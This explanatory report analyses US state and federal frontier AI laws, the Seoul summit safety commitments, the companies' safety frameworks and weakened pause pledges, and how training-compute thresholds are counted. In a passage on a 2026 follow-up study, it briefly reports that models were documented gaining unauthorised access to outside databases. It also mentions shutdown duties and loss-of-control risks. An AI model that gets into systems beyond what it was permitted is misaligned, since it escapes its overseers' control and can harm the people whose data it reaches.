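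Governments may lack the money and expertise to make use of the reports. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body for testing advanced models, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, when a single investor was putting $4 billion into Anthropic. Most state legislatures have no technical advisers. The reports may also be incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues point out that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

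A badly designed disclosure duty could reduce the amount of evidence. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can later persuade a jury. If a law required companies to publish only the risks they had documented, their safest course would be to document fewer. Casper and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies to assess risks as well as publish the assessments. They would also let courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, so that sparse documentation would count against the company.

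### Whether disclosure is the cheaper mistake

Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure costs little because companies already produce most of the information for their own use and pay for an incident report only when there is an incident. Governments also pay, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports. They expect the benefits to be far larger because cyberattacks are so expensive. But a state that budgets almost nothing for reading reports shouldn't expect comparable benefits.

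The First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech, and courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if it covers information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A company's judgement that its model poses an acceptable risk fits that category less easily than the amount of computing power the company used.

Developers may worry less about the paperwork than that the information they disclose could persuade legislators to pass stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen but don't regard it as an objection, because a disclosure law serves its purpose if legislators read the evidence and decide that it justifies a stricter rule. This reply is convincing when the evidence is sound, but weaker when legislators overreact to an alarming report. Companies that fear such a reaction have a reason to write bland reports.

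The comparison with a mistaken rule depends on prescriptive rules often going wrong, but the three successes Bommasani and colleagues describe all came mainly from substantive rules. American regulators assess the safety of pesticides and restrict their use. Building codes set the maximum height of a stair. Car makers have had to fit seat belts since 1968, and belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Each of these rules is based on something engineers or toxicologists can measure, and the building codes took a great deal of trial and error. AI has few comparable measurements so far. For hazards nobody can yet measure, a mistaken disclosure rule is therefore less harmful than a mistaken prescriptive one, but that advantage shrinks for any hazard testers learn to measure well.

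Disclosure could still do harm if it took the place of a better policy. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for cases where a government pursues openness but nothing of substance changes. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency is a means to accountability and "often insufficient" without ways to verify what companies publish. They recommend making disclosures public, so that journalists and academics can use them too, and having a concrete plan for acting on the information.

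*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to which several of the original authors contributed, revisited the argument a year after SB 53 passed. By then some risks that had been hypothetical in 2025 had been documented, including models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. The follow-up still defends the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy, but calls it a first step that "should not be the final chapter". If California gathered good evidence about a serious hazard and then passed no rule against it, the state would lose most of the benefit claimed for the law in this argument.

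## Summit commitments and how far companies kept them

The argument for disclosure laws assumes that AI companies will not reliably share what they know unless required to. Governments first asked companies to act voluntarily. From 2023 they held a series of international AI summits, and leading developers made public promises around them, so there is now a record of what such promises achieve.

### Bletchley and Seoul

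The first summit opened at Bletchley Park in England on November 1, 2023, and that day 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). The passage quoted in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* says that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. The governments encouraged developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The declaration set no deadline, and only governments agreed to it.

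At Britain's request, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published safety policies before the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

Companies made their own pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung, Mistral of France and Zhipu.ai of China. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined later.

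In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, reproduced by AGORA (2024), signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how they chose those thresholds, and monitor how close each model came to crossing one. They would also describe how they planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold.

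Suppose a developer decides that none of its models may guide a novice through making a pathogen, and tests show that a new model can. The developer adds filters to block such requests and tests again. If testers still get usable instructions, it must withhold the model. Bengio and colleagues call promises like this "if-then commitments" and describe them as a key part of company frameworks.

Each signatory was to set all this out in a published safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Signatories also promised to assign staff and resources to the work and to be open about how they carried it out, but they could withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also had to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public took part in assessing their models,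 so a company that involved no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so.

### Each company's own thresholds

The Seoul text doesn't list the hazards that a framework must cover or define "severe". Companies may base their thresholds on what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. They should take advice from their home governments "as appropriate". The main constraint is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

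This freedom allowed for what the signatories called the "evolving state of the science", since a threshold that governments fixed in 2024 might have been a poor guess. But it also lets companies keep the same promise while preparing for different disasters. The table draws on summaries of company frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

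| Company | Main hazards covered | Harm the company has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Severe harm |
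| Meta | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects |

An attack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would be well over Anthropic's figure and below OpenAI's. Anthropic's figure comes from a second document, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. That document covers hacking, for which the company's main safety policy sets no capability threshold. Meta considers only outcomes that nobody could currently cause without general-purpose AI, so a model that only made an existing kind of attack easier might fall outside its framework.

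Governments planned to narrow these differences. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Nine months later in Paris, experts from AI companies and from the nuclear and aviation industries met to discuss what role thresholds should play, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, but they were still some way from agreeing on a threshold.

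### Later summits and the Hiroshima scheme

The Seoul frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, but severe risk was no longer the summit's main subject. According to the EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, 58 countries signed the summit's political statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. India took over as host for February 2026, with a planned focus on AI's impact. When the Future of Life Institute graded companies in mid-2026, the Seoul promise was still the only summit promise it checked.

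The G7 group of large democracies runs a separate scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, developers of advanced AI have been able to fill in a long questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers in full. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports, but Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The common form makes companies easier to compare, but taking part is voluntary, and there is no minimum standard, so a company could participate fully while describing weak practices.

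### Who published a framework

By September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, only four companies had published a safety framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Many of the rest waited until close to the deadline of February 10, 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the 16 original signatories when the deadline passed. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the group found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

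"Fully met" meant only that a company had publicly addressed every component of the promise. The Midas Project also graded the companies. According to its press release, reprinted as Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), Anthropic got the top grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including those that had published on time.

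More frameworks followed, and 12 of the 20 eventual signatories have published one, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken the promise, which is a fair reading of the text because it required a framework "focused on severe risks".

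None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has published a framework. Chinese companies have also signed a set of domestic commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found closely resembles the Seoul text. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed at Seoul, signed the domestic version, as did Zhipu, now called Z.ai. By June 2026, none of these companies had published its own framework.

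### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on what they commit each company to do, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

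These scores are very low, partly because of the criteria used. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI, whereas aviation has had decades to develop its methods. One of them was the lead author of the risk management scheme behind the criteria, and a company might reasonably prefer a different scheme. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion, from whichever competitor had it, would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies therefore fall well short of what others in the industry have already agreed to do.

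The gap is widest on governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The median governance score was 20%, and copying the best practices would raise it to 75%. Companies can appoint a risk officer or commission an internal audit without new science, yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues also found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. They fail the standard in the Seoul text, under which outsiders or the company should be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. The study covers only what companies wrote down, so their practice could be better or worse.

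An older set of promises gives some evidence of whether companies keep their commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models and protecting their weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from the companies, up to the end of 2024, that they had met each one. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

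A zero here means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reason not to reveal their defences to thieves, and they had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Without public evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a company has excellent security or none. Wang and colleagues blame the scheme's design, because the White House created no way to monitor what companies did.

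The Future of Life Institute grades a much wider range of conduct. For the July 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to June 3, and seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | December 2025 | July 2026 |
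|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

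Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in 2026. For the top three, the drop is too small to mean much, especially since the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on military use and on major incidents. A drop of 0.03 lowered OpenAI's grade by one step. xAI and DeepSeek fell further, by about half a point each.

The index measures more than whether companies kept their promises. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could honour everything it signed at Seoul and still lose marks on both. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of scale. The reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B- using indicators from SaferAI, whose own researchers had given an earlier version of the framework 34%.

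The evidence behind the grades includes OpenAI's disclosure that outside testers finished testing a model only after it had been used widely inside the company. The Seoul signatories had promised to assess a model before deploying it, but the text doesn't specify whether internal use counts as deployment.

### Promises that companies weakened

The most demanding part of the Seoul text is the promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges in their own frameworks to pause if a model came close to a dangerous threshold.

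Anthropic's change to its pause commitment attracted the most criticism. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023 and version 3.0 to February 2026. Anthropic had once committed to pause by itself, but it now says it will consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

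Some of the companies give competition as the reason. They argue that stopping alone would not prevent the danger if a less careful rival then built the same model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But their support depended on several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

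The reasoning is partly sound, since one company's pause might well achieve little, but it causes a problem when every company adopts it. If each of two companies will hold back a dangerous model only when the other does, both can release their models without breaking their word. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that when companies measure their risk against that of competitors, standards can fall across the industry without any company looking worse than the rest.

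It is less clear whether the companies broke the Seoul commitments. The promise not to deploy a model above the threshold has no exception for what competitors do. But each company sets its own threshold, so it can raise the threshold without breaking the promise. The text also allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain the change and their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification", and that without a log of changes outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. A company that revised its framework without explaining why broke a promise, though a smaller one than the promise not to deploy.

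### What the record says about law

A good deal of evidence supports the view that voluntary promises created the practice that legislators later made compulsory. The number of company frameworks rose from four in September 2024 to at least 12 by November 2025, with over half of those announced in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the international assessment. SB 53, which gives these documents legal force, could build on an existing practice. When the companies signed, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

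The summits deserve only part of the credit for these frameworks. Anthropic published its framework before Bletchley and OpenAI published its own before Seoul, so companies invented the practice and governments helped to spread it. Among the nine companies in the index, five of the seven signatories have a framework and neither of the two non-signatories does. Signing may explain this pattern, but so might pressure from American and European regulators, since all five companies with frameworks are American and the two signatories without one are Chinese and French. The Future of Life Institute notes that the five published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

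On the other reading, the weakness of the promises shows why a law was needed. Eight of 20 signatories never published what they had promised and faced no consequences. The companies that did publish kept the right to change their minds, and several did so once pausing began to look expensive. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the voluntary system is eroding before governments have created a durable alternative. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in 2024 but warned that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

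The second reading is right about restraint, but it supports a different law from the ones the states passed. Probably few of the eight companies that failed to publish frameworks train models large enough for the state laws to cover. The largest American developers were already publishing theirs, but they gave up the promise to stop. A duty to publish doesn't restore that promise, because a company can comply by publishing a framework without it.

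## How three states came to choose disclosure over safety standards

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that could have stopped a dangerous AI release. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws that set no limit of their own on what a company may release. Earlier drafts in California and New York were stricter, and comparing the drafts shows when legislators dropped each duty and, in some cases, why.

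### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut their models down, take reasonable measures against critical harm, and refrain from releasing unreasonably risky models. They would also have needed cybersecurity safeguards before training began, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and the Attorney General could have demanded unredacted records.

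The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model, with penalties starting at $50,000. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model.

Newsom gave three main reasons for the veto. The bill covered models based on their size and cost, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. And it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not object to state regulation itself, writing that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might well be warranted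 if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's first two reasons would also have counted against SB 53, which he signed a year later. It too selects models by training computation, regardless of the setting in which they are used. The main differences are that SB 53 requires far less for the models it covers, and that by then Newsom had the expert report he had asked for.

### California rebuilds the bill

SB 53 began as a smaller bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The governor's working group published its report on June 17, 2025, and three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, added the transparency rules. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he added them to follow the working group's "trust, but verify" approach and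 to turn the promises companies had made at Seoul into law, so that all the largest developers would face the same requirements.

The July draft had no safety standard. In the Seoul example, the developer's new model still gives usable instructions for making a pathogen after the developer adds filters. SB 1047 would very probably have forbidden the model's release. According to the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July draft would have allowed it, but if the release posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish its reasons for releasing the model and the limits of the tests it relied on.

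The committee then proposed amendments that strengthened the draft. Developers would have to state the capability thresholds they used and disclose when a model crossed one. Outside auditors would check each year whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have to disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency. Committee staff noted that this was "a disclosure requirement only", unlike the shutdown duty in SB 1047.

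By the next hearing, on September 11, much of this had been removed. Staff had called the bill "light-touch" in July and now called it "very light-touch". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists over a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the fullest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, and would send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead. The Attorney General could no longer update by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology would advise the legislature on this each year.

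The staff's September summary of the bill also omits the duties to disclose whether a model can be shut down and to explain a decision to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The developer with the pathogen problem would now have to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. The law would stop the release only if the company's own framework ruled it out.

Some changes instead made the bill stricter. The July draft required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocol, and the September version also required them to comply with it. The threshold for a catastrophic risk also fell, from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

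### New York passes a ban and repeals it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill about whistleblowers and computing. The act included a duty much like one in the bill Newsom had vetoed. According to the National Law Review, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model whose release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, caused in one of the ways the act specified. When both bills were awaiting a governor's signature, the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed this ban first among their differences.

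Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with the ban still in it. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes DLA Piper lawyer Michael Atleson, who called the duties to install safeguards and to withhold unsafe models "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. But Hochul had already agreed with legislators to change the act. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticized broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" and promised clarifications.

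The amendment, S.8828, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, goes beyond clarification and replaces the original article. The text published by the New York State Senate does not ban releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, require developers to be able to shut a model down, or require audits. A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how it uses outside assessors, but the article sets no minimum for either. Much of the wording comes from California's law, including the finding about developers "taking due care".

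New York still bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people. The act's only remaining ban is therefore unrelated to the safety of the model.

The amended act is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can bring fines of up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that New York, unlike California, expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else caused the harm.

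Hochul's objection that "unreasonable risk" is vague has some merit, since the term is hard to apply when nobody can reliably measure the risk. But legislators could have defined the term or had a regulator define it. Instead, they removed the ban, which brought New York into line with California.

### What Illinois copied

When Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, Illinois adopted the main definitions that California and New York already shared: the computing threshold, the $500 million revenue threshold, catastrophic risk and the four kinds of critical safety incident. It also adopted the requirements to publish a framework and report incidents, but did not revive the release ban.

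Illinois did bring back the independent audit that California had dropped, and it starts in January 2028, two years earlier than California's would have. Auditors check what a company does against a document, so the duty is still procedural. The audit was the easier to restore of the two stricter duties that legislators had removed elsewhere, because it doesn't require anyone to decide how safe a model must be.

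The table sets the drafts beside the final laws. A dash means that legal summaries of the text mention no such duty.

| Text | Safety standard | Independent audit | Disclosure | Incident reporting | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Reasonable measures against critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Redacted records | Yes | Must be able to shut down |
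| SB 53 with committee amendments, July 2025 | None | Yearly from 2030 | Safety protocol, model reports and internal-use assessments, all public | 15 days | Must disclose whether it can |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | None | None | Public framework and model reports; confidential internal-use summaries | 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | Safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | — | Safety protocol | Yes | — |
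| RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | None | None | As in SB 53, plus a registration statement | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | None | From 2028 | Public framework and model reports | Yes | — |

### Expert advice and bargaining

Supporters can say that the states chose disclosure on expert advice, and critics can say that industry pressure weakened the laws. The record in California supports the first explanation for some parts of its law and the second for others.

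The working group argued that governments should first collect the evidence they lack, which can explain why SB 53 has no safety standard. The July draft already had no standard, two months before the cuts that staff attributed to the opposition. But Wiener had another reason to leave it out. Newsom had vetoed his last bill, and would find it harder to veto one based on his own experts' advice. Either motive would have led to the same draft, so the documents are not evidence for one over the other.

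Several of the September cuts went against expert advice, so that advice can't explain them. The cuts removed audits that committee staff had added expressly to carry out the working group's recommendation on outside assessment. The working group also wanted a way to update the legal thresholds as the technology changed, but the final bill leaves that to the legislature. The group had noted that rules on internal deployment are common for high-risk technologies, yet the public lost access to the internal-use assessments. If the law is meant to produce evidence, each of these cuts made it less effective.

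Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. This is consistent with the staff's phrase "opposition concerns", although the committee doesn't record which group asked for which cut.

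The bargain is easier to see in New York, because Hochul announced it when she signed the bill. Her memorandum is evidence that she made a deal with the legislature, and of the reason she gave for it, but not that companies got what they had asked for, even if the result suited them.

CSIS finds that, across the states up to June 2026, the strictest bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. This may be because legislators prefer duties that companies have already shown they can meet, or because companies fight hardest against duties they don't already meet. Both probably contributed, and the second is a reason to doubt that three states independently judged disclosure to be the best policy. New York also rewrote its act to match California's, and Illinois could copy from both.

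### The federal challenge

Federal law could still preempt all three state laws, since a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Preemption normally requires a federal statute or a regulation made under one. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a draft policy statement under which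 a state AI law can be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state law. EPIC's argument is strong for the order itself, which can direct federal lawyers to sue but can't repeal a state statute.

The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which was not limited to frontier models. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any judge decided whether the suits had merit, so they set no precedent for the frontier laws. The new act is based on giving notice, which means Colorado too moved from substantive duties towards disclosure. EPIC objected that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

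*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked shift among Trump administration officials after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. They had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers would have become national standards (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

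In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. General laws, rules for businesses that use AI and protections for minors would be exempt.

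The bill that would displace the state disclosure laws is stricter than any of them, and it is closer to SB 1047 than any law a state has enacted. An official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and large developers would face yearly audits. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, with the option to renew. Defying such an order could cost $10 million a day.

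None of this is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate draft that would create a duty of care would also override state laws. On November 19, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast expects the debate there to start from the rewritten bill.

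### One national rule or several state laws

Obernolte argues that a single standard would give developers "clear rules of the road", and the bill's summary, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), warns of a patchwork of state regulations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also lists uniformity among the reasons the sponsors gave for their June draft.

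So far, the patchwork of state laws on frontier models is small. The three states share their main definitions, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's and California's reporting requirements. Both states also let their agencies accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction, because New York's regulator can add requirements, Illinois already requires an audit that the others don't, and other states could pass quite different laws.

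A better argument for federal action is that Congress could do things the states have declined to do, such as let an official suspend a model. Anyone who thinks disclosure is too weak might reasonably give up three state disclosure laws for a federal law that did this.

The main argument for state action is that states can act sooner. California's law has been in force since January 2026, while Congress has yet to pass anything comparable. States can also correct a mistake without waiting for Congress, unless a federal statute bars them from legislating on the subject. Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but worse than nothing as written because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act's three areas are narrower, which partly answers that criticism.

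Floor preemption would answer more of it, but a state could always add a stricter rule, so the bill's sponsors would lose the uniformity they wanted. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose Congress required yearly audits but gave developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's act would be stricter than the federal law on reporting and weaker on audits, and a court would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

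## Who is covered, and what counts as catastrophic risk

Until Congress acts, four definitions that California wrote and New York and Illinois adopted set the scope of American frontier AI law. Three of them (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer) determine which companies have duties, and the fourth, catastrophic risk, determines which dangers those duties concern.

### Models and developers

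SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). According to CSIS, American bills took the idea of a high computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110.

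The generality requirement excludes some dangerous systems regardless of size. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design AI system to select for toxicity instead of against it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. A system that only designs molecules is not a foundation model, so SB 53 would not apply to it, although chemical weapons are among the dangers the act lists.

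A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use enough computing power for it to qualify as a frontier model. A company can therefore have duties months before it has a product. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies and subsidiaries, so a large technology company can't avoid the fullest duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small separate company.

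Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments, and only they face civil penalties. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law, but the act sets no fine for it. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same gap.

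### Counting the operations

Developers often keep their computing totals secret, but outsiders can estimate them with a common rule of thumb:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, in which case only that fraction counts.

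A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, which is over the threshold. One with 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.3 × 10^24, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

The total also includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a developer trains the trillion-parameter model on only 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 operations. It then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model.

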